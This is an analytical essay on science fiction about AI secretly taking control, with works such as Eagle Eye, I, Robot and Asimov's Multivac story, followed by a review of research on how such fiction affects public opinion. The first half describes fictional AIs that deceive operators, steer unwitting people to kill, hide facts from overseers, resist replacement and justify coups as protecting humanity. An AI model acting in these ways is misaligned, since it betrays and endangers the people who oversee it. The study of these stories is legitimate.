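The Entity also uses false information on land. While the American agent Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise) runs through Venice, it breaks into his team's radio and gives him directions in the voice of his colleague Benji Dunn. The directions lead Hunt into a fight, and meanwhile Gabriel, a human who works for the Entity, kills Hunt's friend Ilsa Faust. American intelligence officials fear such tricks enough to employ rooms full of typists to copy digital records onto paper, where the Entity can't alter them.

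The Entity can't erase the wreck, however. A chamber in the Sevastopol still holds the Entity's original source code, which somebody could use to control or destroy it, and most of the film is a chase after the two halves of the chamber's key. Denlinger, the US director of national intelligence, knows where the chamber is because the Entity began as a cyberweapon for sabotaging that submarine. He hopes to form an alliance with the Entity, but Gabriel kills him on a train because nobody else knows the secret. This murder isn't subtle, because the Entity can deceive people through their instruments only while they depend on them, and Denlinger doesn't need any to remember where the chamber is.

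### Multivac picks a boy

In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), Multivac, which chose the government in "Franchise", directs the economy and keeps files on four billion people. Each day it lists the crimes they are likely to commit, so that officials can intervene first. Ali Othman, who has worked with Multivac for most of his life, finds an unprecedented crime on the list and hides it from his chairman, Bernard Gulliman. The crime is an attempt to destroy Multivac, with a probability of 12.3%, and the suspect is Joseph Manners, a mild man from Baltimore.

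Othman has Manners watched and then confines him to his house. The probability rises to 17.3%. Officers arrest Manners and probe his mind. They find no sign of a crime, and the probability rises again, to 22.4%.

Manners has a sixteen-year-old son, Ben, and the officers at the house let him walk out because they have no orders about him. He goes to a Multivac station, where anyone may type in a question, and asks how he can help his father. He gets a card with detailed directions to take the expressway to Washington, tell a guard that he is a courier for a Dr Trumbull, give the same story to the men further in, and push down a small lever when a light turns red. Ben can't see what this has to do with his father, but he trusts Multivac completely. Two men catch him before he reaches the lever. Pushing it would have burned out so many circuits that repairs would have taken a month, and Gulliman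 believes that even a short outage would have brought down the government and the economy.

Afterwards Othman works out that Multivac planned all of it. It chose the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's messengers, and it accused Joseph Manners so that Ben, his son, would come and ask for help. People under eighteen have no file of their own, so a warning about Joseph's file also covered Ben. The officials therefore watched the wrong member of the family.

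The plan may include one more step, which Othman doesn't mention. Earlier that day Ben had been in the gallery at a ceremony for new adults, where an official explained that anyone with a personal problem could take it to Multivac. His parents had also applied for the ticket, and Multivac had picked Ben. Perhaps Asimov only needed to get the boy into the audience, but the choice suits the plan very well.

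Multivac needs almost no physical access. It produces a forecast and a card, and people do the rest. Nobody suspects it, because it appears to be the intended victim. It is exposed because it can't yet break two of its own rules: it must report the probabilities truthfully, and it must keep a record of every answer. The first rule lets Othman use the reported probability to tell whether he is getting closer to the truth. The probability climbs each time he tightens restrictions on the father, falls to 19.6% when he orders a search for the son, and then drops below 4%. The second rule lets him obtain the card itself.

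He expects Multivac to learn to hide facts and to succeed eventually, however careful people are. When he asks it what it wants more than anything else, it answers, "I want to die." Multivac isn't trying to take over, since it already has about as much power as a machine could have and wants to be rid of that power. But a machine that wanted to kill somebody else could use the same method, which is roughly what happens in Hollywood's version of the story.

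### One errand each

Steven Spielberg took the idea for *Eagle Eye* (2008), directed by D. J. Caruso, from "All the Troubles of the World". Its computer, ARIIA, is a secret intelligence system under the Pentagon. ARIIA advises against an attack in Balochistan, but the government goes ahead, and American citizens die in the retaliation. ARIIA decides that the executive branch has become a danger to the people and quotes the Declaration of Independence on the right to abolish a destructive government. It sets out to kill the President and everyone in the line of succession ahead of George Callister, the Secretary of Defense, who had agreed with its advice.

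Under US law the defence secretary is sixth in that line, so the President and five other people have to die before the job passes to Callister. They are usually in different places, but they gather in one room for the State of the Union address, which one cabinet member misses in case of a disaster. ARIIA intends Callister to be that member. Like Samaritan in New York, it wants the law to install its candidate once certain people are dead, but its plan requires many more deaths.

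ARIIA gets the bomb into the Capitol in separate parts. It diverts a crystalline explosive to a gem cutter, who sets it in a necklace. In Chicago, another man hides a sonic trigger in a trumpet that belongs to Sam, a boy in a school band, and ARIIA redirects the band to play for the President. It has already threatened to harm Sam unless his mother, Rachel Holloman, obeys a woman's voice on the telephone, and she ends up in the audience wearing the necklace. The right note from Sam's trumpet would set off the explosive. Cutting a gem, posting a trumpet and wearing a necklace are all harmless enough on their own, and neither Rachel nor Sam knows about the bomb.

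ARIIA also needs Jerry Shaw, a copy shop worker whose identical twin, Ethan, was an Air Force officer who monitored ARIIA. Ethan had put a biometric lock on ARIIA to stop the plan. ARIIA killed him in a staged car crash and now needs Jerry to pass for him and open the lock. To recruit Jerry, it puts a large sum of money in his bank account and fills his flat with weapons and bomb-making materials, then phones to tell him that the FBI is about to arrest him. If the plan worked, Jerry would look like an obvious terrorist whose dead brother had worked at the Pentagon, and few investigators would look further.

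To carry out its plan, ARIIA has to control traffic lights, cranes, power lines, mobile phones, parcel deliveries and bank accounts. Reviewers mostly found the plot preposterous, and simple arithmetic supports their view. Suppose the plan depends on ten strangers, and each has a 90% chance of doing the right thing at the right moment. The chance that all ten do is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty strangers, it is about 12%. ARIIA can watch them and correct some of their mistakes. It has to do this almost immediately, when Jerry doesn't believe the first call and the FBI catches him.

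Dividing the work also leaves behind frightened people who have heard the voice. But the staged crash does the most damage to the plan, because Zoe Perez, an Air Force investigator, looks into Ethan's death as she would any other officer's. She and a colleague find evidence of a memory card that Ethan had hidden in ARIIA's chamber. They destroy the computer, but it first sends the order to proceed. Jerry gets into the Capitol and breaks up the concert by firing a gun at the ceiling.

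### Weapons that nobody ordered

A computer with a workshop could kill without these accomplices. In Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), a computer called Vulcan 3 openly sets policy for Unity, the organisation that has run the world since a third world war, but carries out some of its killings in secret.

Unity is fighting a rebel movement, the Healers. Unity's leader, Jason Dill, keeps all news of them from Vulcan 3 on the advice of an older computer, Vulcan 2, which fears that Vulcan 3 would order a mass execution. But Vulcan 3 notices the gap in its data, works out that somebody is hiding something, and secretly builds killing machines. Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick* says that as more Unity members die and strange flying weapons appear, readers realize that somebody besides Unity and the Healers is involved. *Vulcan's Hammer*, a plot summary on a website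 about Dick, calls the weapons "hammer-headed robots".

To do this, Vulcan 3 needs materials, tools and a place that nobody inspects, and it has to hide them all. The war helps it avoid suspicion, because each side has good reason to blame the other for a murder. Dill and William Barris, the Unity director for North America, waste time suspecting each other. They eventually make peace and go to a directors' meeting in Geneva, where Dill faces a charge of treason for withholding the data and dies in the fight that breaks out.

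Vulcan 3's weapons expose it. A false figure can pass for a clerical error, but someone must have built the flying robots, and neither Unity nor the Healers had. Once people know who the enemy is, the rest of the novel is an ordinary war, which Vulcan 3 loses.

Vulcan 2 is arguably the better conspirator. It was afraid that its successor, Vulcan 3, would replace it, so it had secretly started the Healer movement to overthrow Vulcan 3. The rebels believed they were fighting rule by computers.

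### Nobody to confess

HAL and Vulcan 3 are unusual because they kill with their own equipment, and both soon give themselves away. The other machines mostly work through people, who seldom know they are helping to kill someone. As far as they know, Ben Manners is helping his father, the captain of the Sevastopol is defending his ship, and the gem cutter is making a necklace. Gabriel, who works for the Entity, and Samaritan's assassin in "Prophets" are exceptions because they kill knowingly.

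This defeats the usual way of solving a murder, which is to find the people who did it and ask them why. A human conspiracy is fragile because any member may confess or boast. Here the people who act have no secret to reveal. Othman's interrogators can read Joseph Manners's mind and still learn nothing, because the plan exists only in the computer they rely on to name suspects.

The investigators who make progress have a second source of information. Simon Lee has exit polls, Mission Control has its other computer, and Perez has what Ethan Shaw left behind. Even then, someone has to suspect the machine. Byerley knew of every case, from all four regions, and still blamed the Society for Humanity, whose members were the victims.

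## What else do the stories have in common, and why?

The first person to suspect the machine tends to be a specialist working alone. In Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* (1993), that person is Enzo Yakuda, a college professor. According to Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997), a review of the American edition, a worldwide computer network controls all production, transport and commerce, and Yakuda theorizes that it might one day compete with humanity for its place in nature. He learns that the network is contaminating the atmosphere with radiation, and then that it plans to kill him. A solar power station's mirror focuses its energy on him and nearly cooks him alive.

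Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) divides this role between two men. The specialist, Alfred Lanning, wrote the laws that stop robots from harming people, and dies in a fall at the start. Del Spooner, a police detective, is almost the only person who doubts that the death was suicide. V.I.K.I., the central computer of the robot maker US Robotics, had been watching Lanning so closely that he could not warn anyone. So he built a robot, Sonny, that could disobey the laws, and made it promise to kill him. Lanning knew that Spooner hated robots and expected him to keep investigating.

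V.I.K.I. tries to kill Spooner without giving itself away. A demolition machine knocks down Lanning's house twelve hours ahead of schedule, with Spooner inside. Then two lorry-loads of robots attack his car in a tunnel, and other robots clear away the wreckage. His lieutenant sees only that a man with a well-known grudge has crashed his car, and takes his badge.

Secrecy makes it easy to write a detective story, with a death to explain and a false suspect. In *I, Robot*, the suspect is the head of US Robotics, whom Spooner blames until he finds him dead too. The hero has to be alone for the same reason. If a dozen colleagues shared Spooner's suspicions, they could get a warrant, and the rest of the film would be an official investigation.

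### Who gives the orders

The head of US Robotics believes he runs the company until V.I.K.I. has him killed. Many of these stories have someone like him, who has a title and an office but is helping to carry out a machine's plan.

In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), the captain of the Axiom, a spaceship where people have lived for about seven hundred years, reads the morning announcements and leaves nearly everything else to the autopilot, Auto. When a probe brings back a living plant, which shows that people could return to Earth, Auto has the plant stolen. The company that built the ship had given up on Earth and secretly ordered its autopilots never to go back. The captain learns of the order only when he insists on an explanation. By then, the executive who gave it has been dead for centuries and can't withdraw it. In *Visions of AI in Popular Culture*, a study by students at SWPS University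 in Warsaw, Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues (2023) read the film as a comment on how AI could manipulate people into obedience.

Ira Levin reverses this trope in *This Perfect Day* (1970). A computer called UniComp tells everyone on Earth where to live, what job to do and whom to marry, and monthly drug treatments keep them content. It also kills them at about 62, with an overdose in the treatment. People take these for natural deaths, partly because some die at 61 and others at 63. Samaritan used no such variation when it exactly reversed the forecast margin in New York, which made its rigging easier to detect.

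Levin's hero, Chip, discovers that several islands have vanished from modern maps. He escapes to one of them, Mallorca, and finds a colony of people the drugs failed to tame. UniComp steers such people to the islands to keep them away from everybody else. Chip recruits some of them to blow up the computer's refrigeration system. They reach the computer, but one of the party draws a gun and leads the others to a luxurious city underneath it.

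The people who live there call themselves the programmers. Their leader is Wei Li Chun, one of the founders of the world state, who has stayed alive by having surgeons transplant his head onto a series of young bodies. He lets rebels get this far as a test, and offers jobs to those who pass. Despite their title, the programmers may not program UniComp, because Wei keeps that privilege for himself. They do administrative work, so they too are servants, though they serve a man rather than a computer.

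The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the novel among revolts against a mechanical mind, and for most of the book Chip thinks he is leading one. The story doesn't meet this report's definition of AI takeover, because Wei never gave up power. He gains a good deal from letting people believe the computer is in charge, since few of them would ask who benefits from a decision they thought nobody had made. His last words, about control, are that there is "joy in having it".

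### For people's own good

V.I.K.I. has a more respectable motive than Wei. Near the end of *I, Robot*, it tells Spooner that people have asked robots to keep them safe, yet people keep fighting wars and poisoning the Earth. It concludes that robots must protect humanity from itself, even if that means sacrificing some lives and some freedoms. Susan Calvin attributes similar reasoning to the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", but with the condition that they do as little harm as possible.

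Sonny accepts that the plan is logical but objects that it seems heartless. Nobody in the film makes the better objection, which is that V.I.K.I. treats its forecast as certain when it compares the deaths it predicts with the deaths it is about to cause. If it is wrong about future wars, the people its robots kill will have died for nothing. People would also probably resist being governed by robots for a long time, and the deaths from that resistance should be counted too.

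This motive is easier for writers to explain than wanting power for its own sake, which requires the machine to have something like ambition. V.I.K.I. needs only an instruction that it applies too broadly. The motive also lets V.I.K.I. argue with the hero. The usual alternative is self-preservation, as in *Computer One*, where the network and humanity are rivals for the same niche. The two motives can overlap, as when Asimov's Machines protect themselves for humanity's sake.

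*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper on using science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, gives a rough count of motives. A language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions by AIs and robots in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common were misinterpreting an order, at 14.8%, and "utilitarian calculation", or accepting harm to some for the greater good of others, at 14.6%. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. Writers therefore seem to prefer machines that mean well. But the language model chose the tags, and they cover every kind of bad decision, so a household robot's mistake counts as much as V.I.K.I.'s coup.

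### One mind with one plan

Nearly every machine in these stories is a single mind with one plan. When V.I.K.I. takes over, thousands of robots that had been cooking dinner and walking dogs turn on their owners at the same moment. They never disagree, because they are all following one computer.

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, have some figures on this. Six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers helped them choose 115 fictional AIs, published between 1912 and 2019. The researchers scored each one from 0 to 1 on several traits, then grouped similar AIs together by computer. They found four groups:

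- 46 human-like characters, such as Astro Boy;
- 26 "buddies", such as HAL 9000, which work with people and usually take the form of a vehicle or tool;
- 25 "infrastructure" systems, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films;
- 18 simple machines with little intelligence.

One trait, "crowd", was the extent to which an AI consists of many units acting together. It averaged 0.01 for the human-like characters, 0.11 for the buddies, 0.16 for the infrastructure systems and only 0.28 even for the simple machines. The experts were looking for variety and included some works because they were unusual, so the sample should, if anything, contain too many swarms.

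Osawa and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but a single mind is also easier to dramatize. It can have a name, a voice and a scene in which it tells the hero what it has done. If ten thousand separate programs each made a slightly bad decision, a government might end up just as helpless, but Spooner would have no single opponent to confront.

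### From a building to a network

The early stories put the computer in one place. UniComp is underground in the Alps, where schoolchildren visit it. The computer in *Computer One* has no single location, because it is the network that links everything else.

This changes how the machine kills and how people can fight it. HAL can reach only the people aboard its ship, while Collins's network can aim a solar power station at a professor. Chip needs explosives and a way in, but Yakuda has no room to break into, so he helps develop a virus with the "externals", who live outside normal communities because they fear the network.

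The figures from Osawa and colleagues show the same shift. None of their infrastructure systems dates from before 1970, and the average publication year is 1994. In their table, these systems make up 14 of the 74 AIs from 1946 to 1995 (19%) and 11 of the 29 from later years (38%). These shares are approximate because the paper's text divides the same 115 AIs between the periods differently.

The starting date of 1970 partly reflects which works were chosen. Murray Leinster had put a network into people's homes in 1946. Publishers Weekly complains that *Computer One* adds little to an old premise and points to Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets. Networks became common in fiction long after writers first wrote about them, probably because readers had started to use one.

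Film-makers have been slower to stop putting the computer in a single building. V.I.K.I. appeared eleven years after Collins's novel and controls its robots by a wireless link, but its brain still hangs in the middle of the company's headquarters, where the hero can reach it.

### The switch at the end

In several of the stories, the danger ends when someone disables a single machine. Spooner injects the brain with microscopic machines that destroy it, and the robots become harmless at once. The captain of the Axiom turns Auto's switch from automatic to manual. Chip blows up UniComp. A film has to finish in about two hours. Switching off the machine ends the danger in a few seconds, without anyone having to reform an institution, but this is possible only because a single mind is in control.

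Some stories use a rival machine instead of a switch, or as well as one. Sonny has to help Spooner because people alone are no match for V.I.K.I.'s robots, and in *Person of Interest* only the Machine comes close to Samaritan's abilities. A rival also lets the writer blame one machine and keep another as a friend. Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* is less comforting, because the older computer starts the revolt against Vulcan 3 out of fear of being replaced.

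"Answer" is barely a page long and makes a joke of the convention. An engineer throws the switch that joins all the computers, and another man asks whether there is a God. "Yes, *now* there is a God," the machine replies. When the engineer leaps for the switch, lightning strikes him down and fuses it shut.

Covert takeover stories begin with people who can't do without the machine, but when the ending is a happier one, the writer has usually forgotten this by the last scene. At the end of *This Perfect Day*, Chip is flying home to Mallorca in a helicopter and sees rain fall in the daytime for the first time, because the old regime allowed it only at night. He has just destroyed the system that supplied drugs, food and instructions to a whole planet of people who have never decided anything for themselves. Asimov is one of the few writers who considered this dependence. In "All the Troubles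 of the World", officials are terrified of losing Multivac for even a short time.

These tropes can be sensible as well as convenient. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) compared the lessons of films and television shows with AI professionals' demands in published manifestos. It found 12 lessons with no connection to the professionals' concerns, and suggested that some might be there because they were "narratively expedient". The lesson that AI will try to subjugate people was not one of the 12, because Sci-fi Interfaces linked it to the demands that AI should not do what people don't want it to do and that the goals of any future general AI should match human ones.

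### What researchers have counted

Several groups have looked for patterns in fiction about AI as a whole. The best-known scheme comes from Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, who surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction. They arranged what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
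| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Whether people get the hope or the fear in each pair depends on whether they control the AI. *Scary Robots*, a public opinion study that uses the same scheme, describes it as a claim about English-language Western stories, so the scheme may not fit fiction from elsewhere.

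A covert takeover belongs most obviously in the last row, though "uprising" suggests something more open. It also fits the second row. People hand over vote counting or economic planning because the work is tedious, and after a while nobody remembers how to do it. In *WALL-E*, people lose control almost entirely because life is easy, and Auto only has to keep things as they are.

Bieńko and colleagues watched 51 films and 22 episodes of series and coded the themes in each. They chose mainly popular works and say that the sample isn't representative. Their counts by decade add up to 113 instances of "humanisation", which covers machines with human bodies or feelings, and 40 of "power relations". "Good citizen", the category meant to cover political choice, rebellion and surveillance, had the fewest, with 3. They included *Person of Interest* and cite it as an example of using enormous datasets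 to predict crime. They had no code for elections or secret political manipulation.

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to sort passages from the plot synopses of 113 films into classes, based on which words occurred together. The largest class, with 27.07% of the classified passages, featured words such as "shoot", "gun" and "truck", and came mostly from the *Terminator* films. The smallest, with 8.28%, featured "president", "government" and "military", and included passages from *Colossus* and *WarGames* (1983). Open violence takes up over three times as much of the text as governments and their computers do. That may overstate the difference, because synopses of action films tend to describe every chase.

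Sorting by vocabulary can also separate stories with similar plots. *Eagle Eye*, in which a computer tries to kill the President and choose his successor, ended up in the same class as *The Matrix*. Typical words in that class include "says", "answer" and "phone", and Peiro and colleagues note how important telephones are in these films.

None of these studies counted stories of covert takeovers. The traits that Osawa and colleagues scored include friendliness but not honesty, and it is hard to say how UniComp should be scored, since it looks after people and then kills them. *SciFi-Benchmark* comes closest, tagging 12.0% of its moments as deceptive behaviour, but that tag would also include trivial lies. The studies therefore don't establish whether stories of secretly rigged elections make up 1% or 10% of fiction about AI. Such stories are clearly much rarer than those about armed robots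 or robots that have feelings.

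## Do such stories change what the public believes about AI?

Research on the effects of AI fiction has focused on the more common stories about robots, such as whether the *Terminator* films turn people against robot weapons and whether science fiction fans are more afraid of AI than other people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but this figure combines the three sources, so we can learn little from it about films alone.

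### How a story might change someone's mind

One explanation is *narrative transportation*, or absorption in a story. A researcher who studies the effects of stories writes in The Conversation's *Could The Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary* that this absorption is a major cause of change in readers' attitudes. This is probably because absorbed people argue back less. Someone watching "Prophets" and hoping that Simon Lee survives is less likely to look for holes in the idea that a computer could steal an election than someone reading the same claim in a newspaper column. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, makes a similar point in an article about Diana Mutz, a political scientist who tested the short-term effect of a single fictional television programme. According to the article, viewers want entertainment and think less critically, and scriptwriters have no duty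 to present both sides.

*Cultivation theory* holds that long exposure to media gradually shifts people's beliefs about the world towards what the media show. The theory originally concerned television as a whole, and researchers later applied it to particular genres. If it applies to AI, people who have watched a hundred stories about hostile machines should think hostile machines more likely than people who have watched two, even if no single film changed anyone's mind.

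People can also use a story as a template for describing the future of AI, whether or not they believe the story. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes research on how students understood human genetics, in which the students drew on magazines, textbooks and fiction and were critical of all of them.

These theories predict different results. If absorption matters most, a single film should have a measurable effect on people who have just watched it. Cultivation could be real even if a single film had no such effect, because it would appear only as a difference between heavy and light viewers. A template affects what people can picture, but may not change what they expect.

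### Experiments with *The Hunger Games*

The best evidence that fiction can change political attitudes comes from experiments that randomly assign who sees a story, so that the groups should differ only in what they have seen. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three such experiments on dystopian fiction. They were not about AI, but the paper defines dystopian fiction as stories about a world dominated by a powerful government "or other controlling entity", which would cover Samaritan and UniComp.

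In the first experiment, 272 adults recruited online were randomly assigned to three groups. One group read an extract from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, another did the same with *Divergent*, and a control group saw nothing until after the questions. Everyone rated various actions against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 in the control group, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*.

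Jones and Paris's second experiment tested whether any violent film would have the same effect. Some students watched car chases and fights from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which had no significant effect, while *The Hunger Games* again did. The third experiment compared *The Hunger Games* with real news reports and footage of the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014, including tear gas and bloody injuries. Students shown *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violence than those shown the news, which had little effect on attitudes to violence.

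Jones and Paris, writing for the political science site Good Authority, put the increases at seven to eight percentage points. These are changes in the average position on the slider, not in the share of people who approve of violence. With all three experiments combined, the average rating for armed rebellion rose from 20 to 27, still much nearer to "never" than to "always". Ratings of civil disobedience hardly changed.

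The third experiment was also less convincing than the other two. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only five points higher than students who saw nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to get a statistically significant result in the expected direction. The combined results are stronger, but they come from questions asked soon after the clips, so they don't show whether the change lasted a week.

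*The Hunger Games* had no detectable effect on trust in politicians, which averaged 39 out of 100 after the story and 37 without it, although many people suppose that dystopias make audiences cynical. People also did not become less willing to take part in politics. Alliance for Peacebuilding's *How does fiction shape politics* reports mixed results on whether the stories made people more concerned about excessive government power.

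Viewers of *The Hunger Games* seem to have adopted the heroine's view of when rebellion is right without deciding that their own government was like hers. This doesn't establish whether films about AI work similarly, but if they do, the audience of *I, Robot* might leave the cinema more willing to approve of destroying a dangerous computer, but no more convinced that one will take over.

### Asking about killer robots

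Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of AI fiction more directly, in the case of autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person making the decision. Campaigners who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare people. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to find out whether this works, as they explain in another article for Good Authority.

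The researchers tested whether people became more hostile to the weapons when the question called them "killer robots". They also showed everyone a list of popular films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about weapons, so that they had just been reminded of the films, which psychologists call *priming*. The other half got it afterwards. Neither the wording nor the priming had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

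Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey. Support for a ban was the same whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever they are called.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, Pintér (2026) adds that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

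The result for fans is partly correlational and partly experimental. Young and Carpenter could not choose who became a fan, so the general difference between fans and other people may have nothing to do with the films. But they randomly chose which fans got the reminder, so if it made those fans more hostile, then thinking about the films did affect their answers. However, the effect appeared in only a small part of the sample, and such results often fail to replicate.

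Young and Carpenter infer that killer robot stories have no significant effect on the general population. That may go too far, because their experiment can't show what Americans would think if nobody had ever made *The Terminator*. A list of titles exposes people to very little fiction, and if most Americans had already seen such films, a reminder may have added little. The experiment does show that campaigners gain no public support by saying "killer robots".

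When people explained their opposition in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons, such as not wanting to leave decisions about killing to machines. This is decent evidence that people have reasons of their own, though they don't always know where their ideas came from.

Public opinion on autonomous weapons can also change. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. An argument about the weapons' purpose apparently affects opinion more than the name people use for them.

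In a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, which Pintér summarises, people read text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, alongside pictures that included film stills. The version they saw affected their views on developing and banning AI. But seeing a still beside a written argument is very different from watching a two-hour story with characters.

Kumar and Rukmini showed science fiction films to 128 engineering students and gave them an article about people and robots. Nearly half then said a technological takeover was realistic. But as Pintér points out, nobody asked the students what they thought beforehand. Without an earlier measurement, or a similar group that watched something else, Kumar and Rukmini could not know whether the films had raised that figure, lowered it or left it unchanged.

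### Are frightened people watching the films, or the films frightening people?

In 2015, Liang and Lee surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans. According to Pintér, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, and the link was moderately strong even after Liang and Lee allowed for differences such as age. About 26% of Americans reported moderate or high fear.

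Cultivation theory predicts that people who watch more science fiction will fear AI more, but the same pattern would appear if anxious people liked frightening films. Suppose that films influence nobody, and that 400 people in a group of 1,000 are worriers. Half of the worriers watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20% of the other 600. AI frightens 60% of the worriers and 20% of the others, however much they watch. Of the 320 heavy viewers, 144 (45%) would then fear AI, compared with 216 (about 32%) of the 680 light viewers.

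Researchers can correct for this only if they have measured what makes people prone to worry. They can easily ask about age, sex and education, but it is harder to measure how much someone likes imagining disasters. They also rely on people to remember how much they watch, and "science fiction" can mean *The Matrix* or a comedy about a friendly robot.

The surveys also disagree with one another. Paul Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that watching more science fiction did not, by itself, predict Americans' support for AI. Fans who followed technology news supported it more, while fans who often talked about technology supported it less. When people described AI in their own words, 13% used the idea of a Pandora's box, 9% described social progress, and 11% mentioned science fiction, such as HAL 9000 or *Star Trek*.

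People who watch more science fiction are sometimes more enthusiastic about the technologies it depicts. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't yet exist, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more in favour of uploading minds, although films often make it look horrible. They were more in favour of transforming planets too, but mainly if they said they became immersed in what they watched. Immersed viewers also thought both technologies were more likely to become real.

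One would expect that pattern from narrative transportation. But anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month was given a zero for immersion, so the score partly measures how often people watched. People who already dream of living on Mars also presumably find it easy to become absorbed in films about it. How closely people followed science news was a more consistent predictor, and was associated with more support for both technologies and more belief in them.

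Age differences are also hard to interpret. In a 2023 Italian survey by Sartori and Bocca, people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. Sartori and Bocca attribute this partly to series such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*, but younger people also have longer careers ahead of them for AI to disrupt, which could explain some of their fear.

Karim Nader and colleagues used focus groups and an online survey to ask Americans about the entertainment itself. When asked for one word to describe AI, 11% named or alluded to a fictional AI such as HAL or R2-D2, the loyal robot from *Star Wars*. Most people thought films and games showed AI as both good and bad. They rated *Black Mirror* the most realistic, at 56.9%. Viewers evidently don't find everything on screen equally believable, but the survey can't show whether *Black Mirror* changed their views or matched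 views they already held.

*Scary Robots*, a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked people how they felt about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had identified in AI stories. The fears worried people, as expected, but so did two of the hopes, gratification and dominance. Only immortality and a life of ease produced more excitement than concern. This suggests that the British public is uneasy even about hopeful stories of AI, though it doesn't show whether stories caused that unease.

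People's feelings about AI differ between countries, though one might expect them to be much the same if Hollywood films, which reach most of the world, were the main influence. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that survey, people in richer countries such as Australia and France mostly described AI as worrying or futuristic, while those in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more enthusiastic. Some of this gap may come from the samples, which in poorer countries contained too many city dwellers. But national differences this clear probably have more to do with jobs, incomes and what people hope technology will do for them.

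In their own survey, Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate the risk and likelihood of short scenarios drawn from a set of 71, including one in which AI considers humans a threat. Overall, the public saw more risk than the experts did but thought the events less likely. That result would be surprising if films simply made people expect whatever they show.

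### What sixty students could imagine

Interviews can show how people use a story when they talk about AI, though they can't measure the size of its effect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT's release (October 2021 to April 2022) and 30 after it (October 2024 to February 2025). None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

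Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the students expected to happen, whereas most surveys combine these questions.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it spontaneously. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation, including one who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

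Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers lack an unexposed group if people who have never seen *The Terminator* still know what happens in it. If the film influenced both groups equally, it would create no difference between them, and the surveys would not detect its influence.

The good futures were much vaguer. Students hoped for cures, better schools or robots to do the washing-up, and often described something close to present-day life with more gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter argue that people find it easier to picture and describe bad AI futures than good ones. They call this an *imagination gap* and attribute it to a lack of positive stories. More than half of the students agreed that the bad future was easier to imagine, and some of those who chose the good one seem to have meant that they preferred it.

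The gap is fairly convincing, at least for these students, but it is less certain that science fiction caused it. As some students pointed out, trouble is easier to describe than contentment in most subjects. Vicsek and Pinter didn't ask about the future of something with fewer famous films, such as farming. If students could describe a farming disaster much better than a farming paradise, films about robots could not be the main reason.

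Most students could imagine a machine dictatorship but didn't expect one. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought films exaggerate a real problem. Many placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which let them take the idea seriously without acting on it. The interviewers may have encouraged such distant dates a little by asking about visions of AI over the next 50 to 100 years.

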